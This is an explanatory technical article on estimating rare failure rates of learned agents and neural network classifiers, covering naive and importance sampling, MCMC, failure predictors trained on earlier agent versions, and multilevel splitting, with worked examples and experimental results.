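# Estimating rare failures of learned agents and classifiers: adversarial search, multilevel splitting and the cross-entropy method

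## Why can random testing miss a failure that matters?

Learned agents and classifiers can fail so seldom that a long random test turns up no failures. The failure rate still matters because people use these systems so often. At a million uses a day, a system that fails once in 110,000 uses fails about nine times a day. Rare-event simulation is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events that happen too seldom to count directly. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) traces one of its main methods to Kahn and Harris's 1951 work on particle transmission. Engineers have since used descendants of that method to estimate how likely a tall building or a bridge is to fail in an earthquake. Between 2018 and 2022, machine learning researchers adapted such methods to neural network classifiers, simulated robots and driving policies.

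### What the failure probability measures

Three things fix the number: a system, an input distribution (the stated distribution of starting conditions, images or other inputs) and a rule for what counts as failure. At the AI company DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, wrote the failure probability as

p = E[c(X, Z)]

Here X is a random draw from the input distribution, and Z is all the other randomness in the agent and its surroundings, which the tester can neither control nor observe. The function c equals 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over both X and Z.

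So p depends on the failure rule and the operating conditions as well as the system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an aircraft safety rule that forbids two planes to be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Doubling both distances raises p even if the software stays the same. Busier airspace would probably raise it too. This example also provides a score, a number that measures how close a case came to failure, which rises the nearer the planes pass. Many failure rules return only yes or no.

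### Search, estimation and proof

Finding one failure, estimating how often failures occur and proving that none exist are separate tasks, but people can easily mistake success at one for success at another.

Search, which engineers call falsification, ends as soon as the tester finds one failing case. That is enough to start debugging, but not to estimate the failure rate p. Uesato and colleagues point out that if a tester knew the chance of failure from every starting condition, the fastest search would run the worst condition repeatedly. This would be useless for estimating p because it gives information about only one point in the input distribution. To estimate p, the tester has to sample failures of every sort and know how the sampling differs from the original distribution.

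Formal verification tries to prove that a system never fails on any permitted input, however improbable. A failure with probability one in a trillion makes that proof impossible, while an estimator would correctly report a tiny failure probability p. Verification also needs a mathematical model of the system's internal workings. Corso and colleagues noted in 2020 that it had worked for small neural networks, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for it. Those larger networks are left with black-box testing, in which the tester only supplies inputs and observes outputs. A finite number of such tests usually can't prove that failures are absent, but if the tester drew the cases at random and none failed, the result can justify an upper limit on p.

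### The cost of naive sampling

Naive sampling means drawing n cases from the input distribution, running the system on each and reporting the fraction that fail. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error as a fraction of the true value:

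√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

The error depends only on np, the number of failures the tester should expect to see, so an error of 10% takes about 100 expected failures in any system. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) works through the example of p = 1/10,000, which requires a million runs. Zuev also stresses, as an advantage of random testing, that its accuracy does not depend on the number of input variables. Engineers therefore often use it to check more sophisticated methods when they can do enough runs.

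An ordinary test set can look adequate because it measures common failures well, yet still miss rare ones. Ten thousand random cases are enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if the failure probability p is 1/110,000, the same ten thousand cases will contain no failure 91% of the time.

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, and it had a failure rate of 1 in 110,000. If a tester gave it 300,000 random trials, slightly more than it had in training, np would be 2.73, and about 6.5% of such tests would end without a fall. Another 18% would end with exactly one fall and an estimate of 1 in 300,000, little more than a third of the true rate. The relative standard error of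 an estimate from 300,000 trials is 61%, and reducing it to 10% would take 11 million trials.

| Trials, as a multiple of 1/p | Trials if p = 1/110,000 | Chance of no failure | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55,000 | 61% | 141% |
| 1 | 110,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 2 | 220,000 | 13.5% | 71% |
| 3 | 330,000 | 5% | 58% |
| 10 | 1,100,000 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 100 | 11,000,000 | practically zero | 10% |

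The row for 2/p trials corrects an error in Appendix A of the DeepMind paper, which gives the chance of missing every failure in that many trials as more than half. The appendix's own formula gives exp(−2), or 13.5%. The chance exceeds one half only below about 0.69/p trials. The paper's main argument still holds, because detecting a failure takes far fewer trials than measuring its rate.

A tester who has seen no failures in n tests can still put an upper limit on the failure probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is almost exactly 3/n. If p were higher, more than 95% of such runs of n tests would include a failure, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates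 of zero, for series of more than 30 patients. A hundred operations without an injury are compatible with an injury rate of up to 3%. For the humanoid, 300,000 trials without a fall would give a limit of 1 in 100,000, just above the true rate of 1 in 110,000.

Random testing requires more trials when the tolerable failure rate is lower. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car maker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, so the crash rate must be below one in 100 million per mile. They estimate that the maker would need to test the car for at least 100 million miles. If it drove 100 million miles without a crash, it would have only 63% confidence (1 − exp(−1)) that the rate was below that limit, and 95% confidence would take 300 million crash-free miles.

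### Importance sampling

Almost all the effort in naive sampling goes into cases that were never going to fail. Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution, one in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Write π(x) for the probability of case x under the input distribution and q(x) for its probability under the new one, the proposal distribution. Let c(x) be 1 if case x fails and 0 if not, leaving out other randomness for the moment. Then

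p = Σ π(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) · [π(x)/q(x)] · c(x)

The equation follows from multiplying and dividing by q(x). The sum on the right is an average over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it by sampling from q. The ratio w(x) = π(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing cases, divided by the total number of draws. The same formula holds when other randomness is present, provided the tester changes only the distribution of x.

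Take an invented car that drives safely on a clear road and always crashes on ice or in fog.

| Condition | Input distribution | Result | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.997 | safe | 0.50 | 1.994 |
| Ice | 0.002 | crash | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Fog | 0.001 | crash | 0.25 | 0.004 |

The true p is 0.003. A thousand draws from the proposal contain about 250 cases of ice and 250 of fog, which give an estimate of (250 × 0.008 + 250 × 0.004)/1,000 = 0.003. The counts vary a little from test to test, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p. It also has much lower variance than naive sampling. With a thousand draws, its relative standard error is 3.5%, compared with 58% for naive sampling, which would need about 270 times as many runs to match it.

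The size of the gain depends on the proposal. The best proposal here is the input distribution restricted to failures, which draws ice two thirds of the time and fog one third. Every weight then equals p, 0.003, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Beck and Zuev show that the same is true whenever the case alone determines the outcome. They also show that this ideal proposal can't be used directly, because writing it down requires knowing p. In practice, one looks for a proposal close to it.

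A poorly chosen proposal can give an estimate that is wrong but looks precise. If the tester forgets about fog and splits the draws evenly between clear road and ice, the estimate settles at 0.002, a third too low, while its apparent relative error is 3.2%, slightly better than before. The identity fails here because it requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can occur. A value barely above zero is not enough in practice. If fog has a proposal probability of 0.0001, the estimate is unbiased again, but nine tests in ten will contain no fog and give about 0.002, while a single foggy draw, with its weight of 10, adds 0.01 to the estimate. Beck and Zuev found the same pattern in a simulated physical system with two separate failure regions, where a proposal aimed at only one of them gave half the true probability with the smallest apparent error of any method they tried.

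A partial remedy is to mix the original distribution back in. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their cases from a proposal aimed at likely failures and the rest from the original distribution. Every possible failure then has some chance of turning up. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), or 2 with an even split, which limits how much a single draw can distort the estimate. A region the proposal overlooks is still no easier to find, since the tester reaches it only through draws from the original distribution. Dietrich and colleagues also warn that the usual limits for failure counts, including the rule of three, do not apply to weighted cases, and derive a replacement that accounts for the largest weight.

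### Sampling by small moves

A good proposal distribution is easy to write down for three kinds of weather, but much harder for hundreds of input variables. Often the tester can recognise a failure or near failure without knowing how to generate one. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) addresses this by starting from a known failure or near failure and changing it a little at a time.

The Metropolis rule determines which changes to keep. Each step proposes a small random change from the current case x to a new case y. If y is at least as probable as x under the target distribution, the chain moves to y. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to y's probability divided by x's, and if it stays at x, x is counted again. For example, suppose the input is a single number with a standard normal distribution and the chain is at 1.0. A proposed move to 1.5 has a ratio of 0.54, so the chain makes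 it 54% of the time. It would always make a proposed move from 1.5 back to 1.0, because 1.0 is more probable.

An example with two cases shows why this gives the right distribution. If A is twice as probable as B, and the chain is equally likely to propose either move, it accepts every move from B to A and half of those from A to B. Moves in the two directions are equally frequent only when the chain spends twice as long at A as at B, which is the proportion wanted. Hastings's extension covers proposals that favour one direction. It multiplies the probability ratio by the chance of proposing the return move divided by the chance of proposing the outward move, as *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2015) explains.

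To sample only failures, the chain also rejects any move to a case that does not fail. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that the rule for accepting moves uses only ratios of probabilities, so a constant that scales the whole distribution, here 1/p, cancels. We can therefore run the chain without knowing p, but for the same reason we cannot work out p from the cases it visits. Successive cases also resemble one another, so a thousand of them give less information than a thousand independent draws, and a chain that takes small steps may never move from one group of failures to another.

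Three methods build on these tools. Uesato and colleagues train a failure predictor on the failures of an agent's earlier versions. This model estimates the chance of failure from a given starting condition, and they use its predictions to build the proposal distribution. Multilevel splitting passes a population of cases through rising levels of a score, using MCMC to refresh the population at each level. It then multiplies the fractions that pass each level to estimate the probability of failure. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of cases, refits the proposal distribution to the highest-scoring ones using their importance weights, and repeats until failures are common enough to measure.

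## How can an agent's earlier failures show where it still fails?

Importance sampling needs some idea of where the failures lie, and a reliable agent fails too rarely to provide much evidence. Even 300,000 episodes of the DeepMind humanoid (an episode is one run of the agent from a given start) would contain only about three falls. That is too few to train a useful model, and the other episodes record only that the humanoid stayed up, so they don't distinguish near misses from easy successes. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not fitting a model to the final agent's own failures, an approach they compare to one step of the cross-entropy method. They learned instead from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. Training had already produced those falls, so collecting them required no extra episodes. Later researchers extended the idea by deliberately weakening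 language models.

### Training the failure predictor

The true probability that the agent fails from start x is f\*(x), which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because the agent and its surroundings also behave randomly. The failure predictor, originally called the "adversarial value function" (AVF), is a model f that approximates f\*.

Each training example consists of a start x, a description θ of the version of the agent that ran from it, and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. θ consists of two numbers, one for how far training had progressed and one for how much random noise the trainers were adding to the agent's actions. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, usually involves such noise so that the agent tries things it otherwise wouldn't. In Humanoid training, copies of the agent ran with different amounts of noise, including none,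 and noisier copies generally fall more often.

The researchers threw away the early part of training, when the agent fails from almost anywhere and a failure carries little information about the start. They kept the last 150,000 episodes for their driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. For driving, the predictor was a small neural network. For the humanoid, where the best versions hardly ever fell, they used a model that looks up the 32 most similar recorded episodes and computes

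f = (b + total weight of the neighbours that failed) / (2b + total weight of all the neighbours)

A neighbour's weight shrinks with its distance from the new case, and b is a constant that the model learns. If no recorded start resembles the new one, all the weights are close to zero and f is near 1/2. That is a very high score for an agent that almost never falls, so unfamiliar poses tend to get tested.

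To test the finished agent, the tester sets θ to the final stage of training and asks for f(x, θ). It may seem unlikely that a model trained mostly on failures of weaker agents could give the right probability for a much stronger one. It doesn't have to. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the failure probability splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here g depends only on the start and h depends only on the version of the agent. Suppose g is 50 for a pose that leans backwards and 1 for an upright one, and h drops from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5 million over training. The agent's failure rate then drops from 1 in 100 episodes to 1 in 100,000 when it starts in the leaning pose, and from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5 million when it starts upright. An earlier agent fails often enough for the tester to measure the 50 to 1 ratio, which is all the tester needs to decide where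 to test.

The predictor needs to get the relative risk of different starts right, but its overall scale hardly matters. An error in h, even by a factor of a thousand, leaves the order of the starts unchanged, so it does not affect a search. In estimation it cancels out, as the formula below shows. An error in g is more serious because it can send the tests to the wrong starts, for example when the final agent's weak point is a twisted pose that the predictor rates as harmless.

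### Searching for a failure

To search, the tester draws n starts from the input distribution, scores them all with f, and runs the agent once from the start with the highest score. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws n new starts and tries again. Scoring a start takes far less time than running an episode, so the researchers measure a search by the number of episodes it runs. They used n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid.

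Drawing new candidates each time spreads the tests over many different starts. Repeatedly running the single highest-scoring start would be quicker only if the predictor f were perfect, and f could easily give its highest score to a harmless start. A larger n relies more on f and spreads the tests less widely.

A larger n, which puts more trust in the failure predictor, would have worked better in these experiments. With n ten times as large, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 5 to 3 for driving and from 33 to 11 for the humanoid. With n ten times smaller, it rose to 23 for driving and 173 for the humanoid. The researchers deliberately left n untuned because someone looking for a first failure in practice would have nothing to tune it on.

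### Estimating the failure rate

Estimation also begins with cheap scoring, but it has to include a much wider range of starts. The tester draws a start x from the input distribution and accepts it with probability f(x)^α, where α is a number the tester chooses. If the tester rejects the start, no episode runs and another draw follows. If the tester accepts it, the agent runs from it once. Accepted starts follow the proposal distribution

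q(x) = π(x) f(x)^α / Z

where π is the input distribution and Z is the average of f^α over it. The tester can measure Z accurately by scoring a large separate batch of starts. The importance weight π(x)/q(x) is then Z/f(x)^α, and after T episodes the estimate is

p̂ = (Z/T) · Σ c / f(x)^α

with c equal to 1 for each failure and 0 for each success. This procedure never uses a formula for π(x). The tester only has to be able to draw from it, which is a great convenience when x is a race track or a standing pose. One can also see why the predictor's scale drops out. If every f is too large by a factor k, then Z and f^α are both too large by k^α, and the two errors cancel.

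The best value is α = 1/2, between naive sampling (α = 0) and testing each start in proportion to its chance of failure (α = 1).

To see why, take any proposal q. Each episode contributes w(x)c to the estimate, where w = π/q. The average of this contribution is p whatever q is, so the proposal with the lowest variance is the one with the smallest average square. Since c is always 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the average of c at start x is f\*(x). The average square is therefore

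M(q) = Σ q(x) [π(x)/q(x)]² f\*(x) = Σ π(x)² f\*(x) / q(x)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ ab)² ≤ (Σ a²)(Σ b²), with equality when a is proportional to b. Put a = π√f\*/√q and b = √q. Then Σ a² is M(q), Σ b² is 1, and the inequality becomes

M(q) ≥ (Σ π(x) √f\*(x))²

Equality holds when q(x) is proportional to π(x)√f\*(x), which is the rule with α = 1/2. The square root makes intuitive sense because a yes-or-no outcome with a small probability f\* has a standard deviation close to √f\*, so the rule runs more episodes where outcomes vary more.

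The previous section gave a different ideal, the input distribution restricted to failures. It is a special case of the ideal here, and applies when the start alone determines the outcome. Then f\* is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square root.

With α = 1 and a perfect predictor, q is πf\*/p, and M(q) = Σ π(x)p = p as long as every start has some chance of failing. Naive sampling also gives M = p, because its weights are all 1. Choosing starts in proportion to their probability of failure therefore saves no tests compared with naive sampling, even when some starts are very likely to fail.

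Suppose 99% of starts are ordinary and lead to failure in one episode per million, while the other 1% are risky and lead to failure in one per thousand. The true failure probability p is 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 11 in a million.

| Rule | Episodes spent on risky starts | Episodes per failure | Episodes for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling (α = 0) | 1% | 91,000 | 9.1 million |
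| Square root (α = 1/2) | 24% | 4,100 | 1.4 million |
| In proportion to f (α = 1) | 91% | 1,100 | 9.1 million |

The square-root rule needs about 6.4 times fewer episodes than naive sampling. The proportional rule produces failures 83 times as fast as naive sampling but needs just as many episodes to estimate p. Its 9.1 million episodes include about 8,300 failures from risky starts, far more than needed, but on average fewer than one from ordinary starts, which account for 9% of p. Each failure from an ordinary start has a weight of 11 and raises the estimate by 11% of p, so nearly all of the error comes from whether the test happens to include none, one or two of these failures.

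All this assumes a perfect predictor. With an imperfect one, Uesato and colleagues suggest adjusting α, since a larger value may work better if f is too high and a smaller one if f is too low.

### The driving and humanoid experiments

The driving agent controls a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Twelve numbers set the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall is a failure. The humanoid, simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo, has 21 movable joints. It has to stay standing, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Its starting poses come from a pool of 60 million that the researchers recorded from another trained agent. They left out every run that ended in a fall, so that the humanoid would never start in a pose where falling was unavoidable.

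They also tried to make the agents fail less often. Extra training on tracks with sharper turns cut the driving agent's failure rate by a factor of about 20, and demonstrations from the other agent cut the humanoid's by a factor of about four. Each driving agent and each humanoid trained for about 270,000 episodes. The search experiments covered five separately trained agents of each kind.

The researchers compared predictor-guided search with naive sampling and with replay, which reran the agent from starts where it had failed during training, beginning with the least noisy copies and the most recent failures. For estimating the failure rate, they counted how many episodes each method needed before 95% of its estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate.

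| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Naive search: median episodes to a failure (range) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay: median episodes to a failure | found none | 10,000 |
| Predictor-guided search: median episodes (range) | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Median search speed-up over naive | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Naive estimation: episodes | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Predictor-guided estimation: episodes | 750 | 15,000 |
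| Saving in estimation | over 14 times | 34 times |

Replaying the starts where an agent had once failed was simpler than using the predictor, but it worked much less well. It found no failures in any of the five driving agents or in one of the five humanoids, because they had learned to handle all of those starts. The predictor, trained on records of the same failures, led to new ones within a few dozen episodes. For the median humanoid, replay needed 300 times as many episodes as the predictor.

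The speed-ups are smaller when measured in time rather than episodes. Naive search took 77 hours to make a humanoid fall and predictor-guided search took 6 minutes, a ratio of 770, compared with 3,100 in episodes. A naive episode took about 2.5 seconds, so the guided search's 33 episodes should have taken less than a minute and a half. Scoring 330,000 candidate poses probably accounts for most of the remaining time. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Including that, the speed-up for the first failure is 61 times, though it would grow if the tester looked for more failures.

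### Choosing among 50 versions

The same estimates can help someone decide which version of an agent to deploy. Training does not make an agent steadily more reliable, so the last version, which people usually choose, may not be the best. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid at even intervals and ran each for 160,000 episodes to find the most reliable. The 8 million episodes took 231 days of processor time. Reliability went up and down during training, and the last version fell once in 50,000 episodes, while two others never fell.

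A tester with a smaller budget could not have reliably picked a good version by naive sampling. Uesato and colleagues found that 36 of the 50 versions never failed under this method, which left no way to choose among them. This is expected, because a version that fails once in 30,000 episodes has a 72% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 90% chance.

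The researchers repeated the selection five times. The versions chosen by naive sampling had a median failure rate of one fall in 30,000 episodes, which was worse than taking the last version without any testing. Those chosen using the predictor-guided estimates had a median of one fall in 100,000, and all five were more reliable than any of the versions chosen by naive sampling.

### Why finding gains more than estimating

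Savings of 14 and 34 times are useful but far smaller than 198 and 3,100. Part of the gap would remain even with a perfect predictor.

Let f_max be the failure probability of the worst start. A perfect search runs that start repeatedly and so finds failures f_max/p times as fast as naive sampling. For estimation, the number of runs needed can fall by a factor of at most about p/(average of √f\*)², provided that failures are rare from every start. Since √f\* is at least f\*/√f_max everywhere, its average is at least p/√f_max, and so this factor is at most f_max/p. It can equal the speed-up in search only if every start either fails at the same rate or never fails. In the worked example, the perfect search is 91 times faster than naive sampling, but the perfect estimate reduces the number of runs by a factor of only 6.4, because it must also check the ordinary starts, which a search can ignore.

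The limit applies when chance affects the outcome after an episode starts. If the starting state determined the outcome, a perfect predictor would give an exact estimate from a single episode. In the humanoid experiments, chance or the predictor's errors had a large effect. Of 10,000 poses, even the one the predictor rated most likely to cause a fall did so in only about one in 33 episodes.

The predictor's errors also matter more in estimation than in search. A search uses only the top of the ranking, so it does not matter if the predictor misjudges most of the other starts. In estimation, a start that the predictor rates too low is seldom tested, but it counts heavily if it is tested and fails. On the humanoid, a naive tester needs about five times as many episodes to get a usable estimate as to find one failure, since a little under five expected failures are enough to land within a factor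 of three of the true rate 95% of the time. With the predictor, a usable estimate takes about 450 times as many episodes as finding one failure, 15,000 compared with 33.

### Do weak and strong agents fail alike?

The method depends on the final agent failing in the same sorts of places as its weaker versions did. The replay results only partly support this. The driving agents no longer failed from any of the recorded starts, but the same kind of track evidently still caused failures.

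A more direct test is to run the finished agent from starts recorded in its training log. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with three simulated agents: one parked a car, one controlled a humanoid and one drove a small car, DonkeyCar, along a track. The percentages below are approximate, calculated from their counts and the failure rates in the logs.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
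|---|---|---|---|
| Starts run again | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Changed from failure to success | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Changed from success to failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Chance of failing now, after an earlier failure | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Chance of failing now, after an earlier success | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of current failures that were earlier successes | 30% | 57% | 44% |

The finished parking agent is about 90 times as likely to fail from a start where an earlier version failed, and the other two agents are about 10 times as likely. But between 30% and 57% of the finished agents' failures came from starts logged as successes. Some of these changes are luck, because each label comes from a single run and the humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators are random. So the figures probably understate how often weak and strong versions fail from the same starts.

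Xu and colleagues also checked whether predictors trained on the old outcomes could rank the new ones. They measured the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which is 50% for guessing. A simple neural network that saw only the starting conditions scored between 65% and 71% on the old outcomes and between 68% and 71% on the new. Their own model, which predicts how a whole episode will unfold, scored above 80% on both. Training on out-of-date labels therefore hardly hurt either model's ranking. This is encouraging for search but less so for estimation, because the variance of an estimate depends on the ratios between scores as well as their order, and Xu and colleagues warn that their scores may not be accurate probabilities.

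Results from other laboratories vary a good deal. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried predictor-guided search on similar parking, humanoid and driving agents. The search found an average of 13, 1 and 5 failures per 100 tests, respectively, while random testing found about 1 for each agent, so there was almost no gain for the humanoid. Their predictors had much less to learn from. Each agent had between 7,000 and 11,000 training episodes, and only 200 to 270 failures remained after they dropped the earliest 30%. The driving predictor was right about only a quarter of the starts it labelled as failures. They also counted a humanoid or driving start as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs, which leaves out starts that are riskier than usual but lead to failure less often than that.

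In a second experiment, Biagiola and Tonella trained agents on easier tasks, which left few recorded failures for parking and driving. Replaying the old failures was again almost useless, finding an average of 1, 1 and 2 failures per 100 tests. They then trained the predictor on a graded measure of how close each episode came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the track. A search guided by this predictor found 3, 12 and 10. Where such a measure exists, the tester can learn from near misses and depends less on outright failures.

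In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) tested the method on a car that has to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. Random testing took an average of 10,738 episodes to find a crash, compared with 6 for the predictor. On a harder version, where the grip varied on a patch of road, the averages were 22,252 and 36. These speed-ups are as large as the original ones, although a task with so few variables is probably an easy case.

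Despite this, Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the predictor's quality varied widely depending on how training had gone. They attributed this to the fact that a policy can get worse before it gets better during reinforcement learning, so its earlier failures may differ from its final ones. Limiting the size of each training step helped only a little. They also tried fitting a distribution to the starts that had failed in training and drawing new tests from it. This took 4 episodes on the harder task but 3,991 on the simpler one. They explain that this approach does worse when the failures in training lie far from those of the finished agent. The predictor still worked on the simpler task, perhaps because it could extrapolate from a pattern such as "faster is worse".

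In all these tasks, much of the difficulty comes from the starting situation. A sharp bend or an awkward pose is hard for a weak agent and still somewhat hard for a strong one. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, found the assumption plausible in such cases but gave an example where it would fail. If an agent learns late in training how to start a car, every situation with a car becomes more dangerous, and no earlier version of the agent could have produced the resulting accidents. The newer experiments provide little evidence about this problem because they use small agents that keep doing one task. Most also use agents that fail in 1% to 13% of episodes. The evidence on very rare failures comes from the DeepMind humanoid and the braking car.

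### Failures that the predictor overlooks

Predictor-guided testing may miss a kind of failure that the final agent has but its predecessors lacked. Uesato and colleagues reply that the estimate is unbiased as long as f is above zero for every start, so a bad predictor makes it less efficient but not wrong on average. In their experiments, the estimates also approached the rates that they had measured by very long naive tests. If a new kind of failure had made up much of the total, a gap between the two would have persisted.

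The first reply is correct, but as with the overlooked fog, an unbiased estimate can still be too low in most tests. In the example where 1% of starts are risky, suppose the predictor recognises only half of the risky starts and scores the rest as ordinary. In a test of 100,000 episodes with the square-root rule, the tester should see about 14 failures from the recognised half. About 60% of such tests will contain no other failures, and the estimate will then be around 5 in a million, less than half the true rate of 11 in a million. The tester would have little reason to doubt that estimate after seeing 14 failures.

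The researchers' most practical suggestion is to run naive sampling alongside the predictor-guided search, with one ordinary episode for each guided one. The combined search takes at most twice as long as the faster method would alone, so even a worthless predictor can at most double the time random testing needs to find a failure.

Adding naive episodes protects an estimate much less. The predictor-guided estimate for the humanoid took 15,000 episodes. Another 15,000 naive episodes would contain no fall 87% of the time, and by the rule of three, seeing no falls would limit the failure rate only to 1 in 5,000, which is 22 times the true rate. The extra episodes would be likely to reveal an overlooked kind of failure only if it were much more common than all the known kinds combined.

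## How does multilevel splitting turn one rare event into several common ones?

Multilevel splitting needs only a score for how close each case is to failure, whereas a failure predictor needs a record of failures by earlier versions of the agent. With a suitable score, a failure with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, where about one in ten of the cases that reach each step pass it.

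### From radiation shields to static problems

The method began with work on radiation shields. At RAND, Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, estimated how much radiation gets through a shield by simulating the paths of individual particles. A good shield stops almost all of them, so most simulated paths reveal very little about the few that get through. Kahn and Harris addressed this by copying a particle once it had got part of the way through the shield and then following each copy separately. Their paper appeared in *Monte Carlo method*, the proceedings of a 1949 symposium in Los Angeles, edited by Householder, Forsythe and Germond (1951).

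An image shown to a classifier has no partly finished path to copy, as a particle crossing a shield does, because there is only one draw and one outcome. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, used MCMC on such static problems to produce new cases at least as close to failure as the ones already found. This seems to have been the first use of splitting on a static problem, according to *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011). Au and Beck did not connect their method with splitting, and specialists in rare events overlooked it for years. In 2007 Cérou and Guyader published a way to choose the levels during the run, which they called adaptive multilevel splitting. Their later paper, *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014),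 treats subset simulation and adaptive splitting as two names for one method.

### The product of conditional probabilities

Let S(x) be the score of case x, and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where L_K is the failure threshold. A case that reaches L₂ must also have reached L₁, so by the definition of conditional probability

P(S ≥ L₂) = P(S ≥ L₁) · P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁)

Applying the same step to each further level gives

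p = P₁ · P₂ · … · P_K, where P_k = P(S ≥ L_k | S ≥ L_{k−1})

and P₁ is simply P(S ≥ L₁). Six factors of 0.1 make one in a million, and a tester can measure a probability of 0.1 with a few hundred cases.

Suppose for now that the tester can draw N independent cases above each level. The fraction that reach the next level then has a relative variance (the square of the relative standard error) of (1 − P_k)/(N·P_k). When the errors are small and independent, the relative variances of the factors add up:

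relative variance of p̂ ≈ (1/N) · Σ (1 − P_k)/P_k

The sum is smallest when all the factors are equal. For example, a tester could divide a probability of 0.01 into 0.1 × 0.1, which gives (9 + 9)/N, or into 0.5 × 0.02, which gives (1 + 49)/N. The uneven division has nearly three times the variance because its second step is still a fairly rare event.

Splitting doesn't need a proposal distribution. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm in an idealized setting*, gives this as the main difference from importance sampling. Splitting also has no importance weights, so a single heavily weighted draw can't distort the estimate.

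### The adaptive algorithm

Equal factors require well-placed levels, and the tester rarely knows in advance how the scores are distributed. The adaptive algorithm therefore sets each level from the current population. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used essentially this version to test neural network classifiers:

1. Draw N cases from the input distribution and score them.
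2. Sort the cases by score and set the next level so that a fraction ρ of them reach it. If this level would be above the failure threshold, use the threshold instead.
3. Discard the cases below the level and multiply the running estimate by the fraction that remain.
4. If the level is the failure threshold, stop.
5. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N cases again.
6. Alter each copy with a series of MCMC moves, rejecting any move that would take it below the level. Then score the new population and return to step 2.

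Suppose the input is one number from a standard normal distribution, the score is the number itself, and failure means a value of at least 4.753, which has a probability of one in a million. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the levels will be close to these:

| Round | Level | Share of the input distribution that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
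| 4 | 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 4.75 (failure) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The highest of the first 10,000 draws is typically about 3.8, well short of failure. The algorithm keeps the top 1,000, all above about 1.28, and copies them until there are 10,000 again. The copies then move by the Metropolis rule, but never below 1.28, so a copy at 1.40 can't move to 1.10 even though 1.10 is more probable. After enough moves, a copy's position no longer depends on where it started. The population then resembles 10,000 new draws from the part of the distribution above 1.28, and about a tenth of them exceed 2.33.

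If the copies never moved, the algorithm would only select from its original draws. About 1,000 distinct cases would survive the first round, 100 the second, ten the third and one the fourth. The population would then be 10,000 copies of a single case at about 3.8, and the level could not rise any further.

The size of the moves also matters. Very small moves are nearly always accepted but take a long time to get a copy far from its starting point, while very large ones are nearly always rejected. Guyader and colleagues suggest making the moves about 10% smaller whenever fewer than a fifth are accepted. When there are hundreds of input variables, a move that changes all of them at once is very likely to be rejected, so Au and Beck generated the change to each variable separately.

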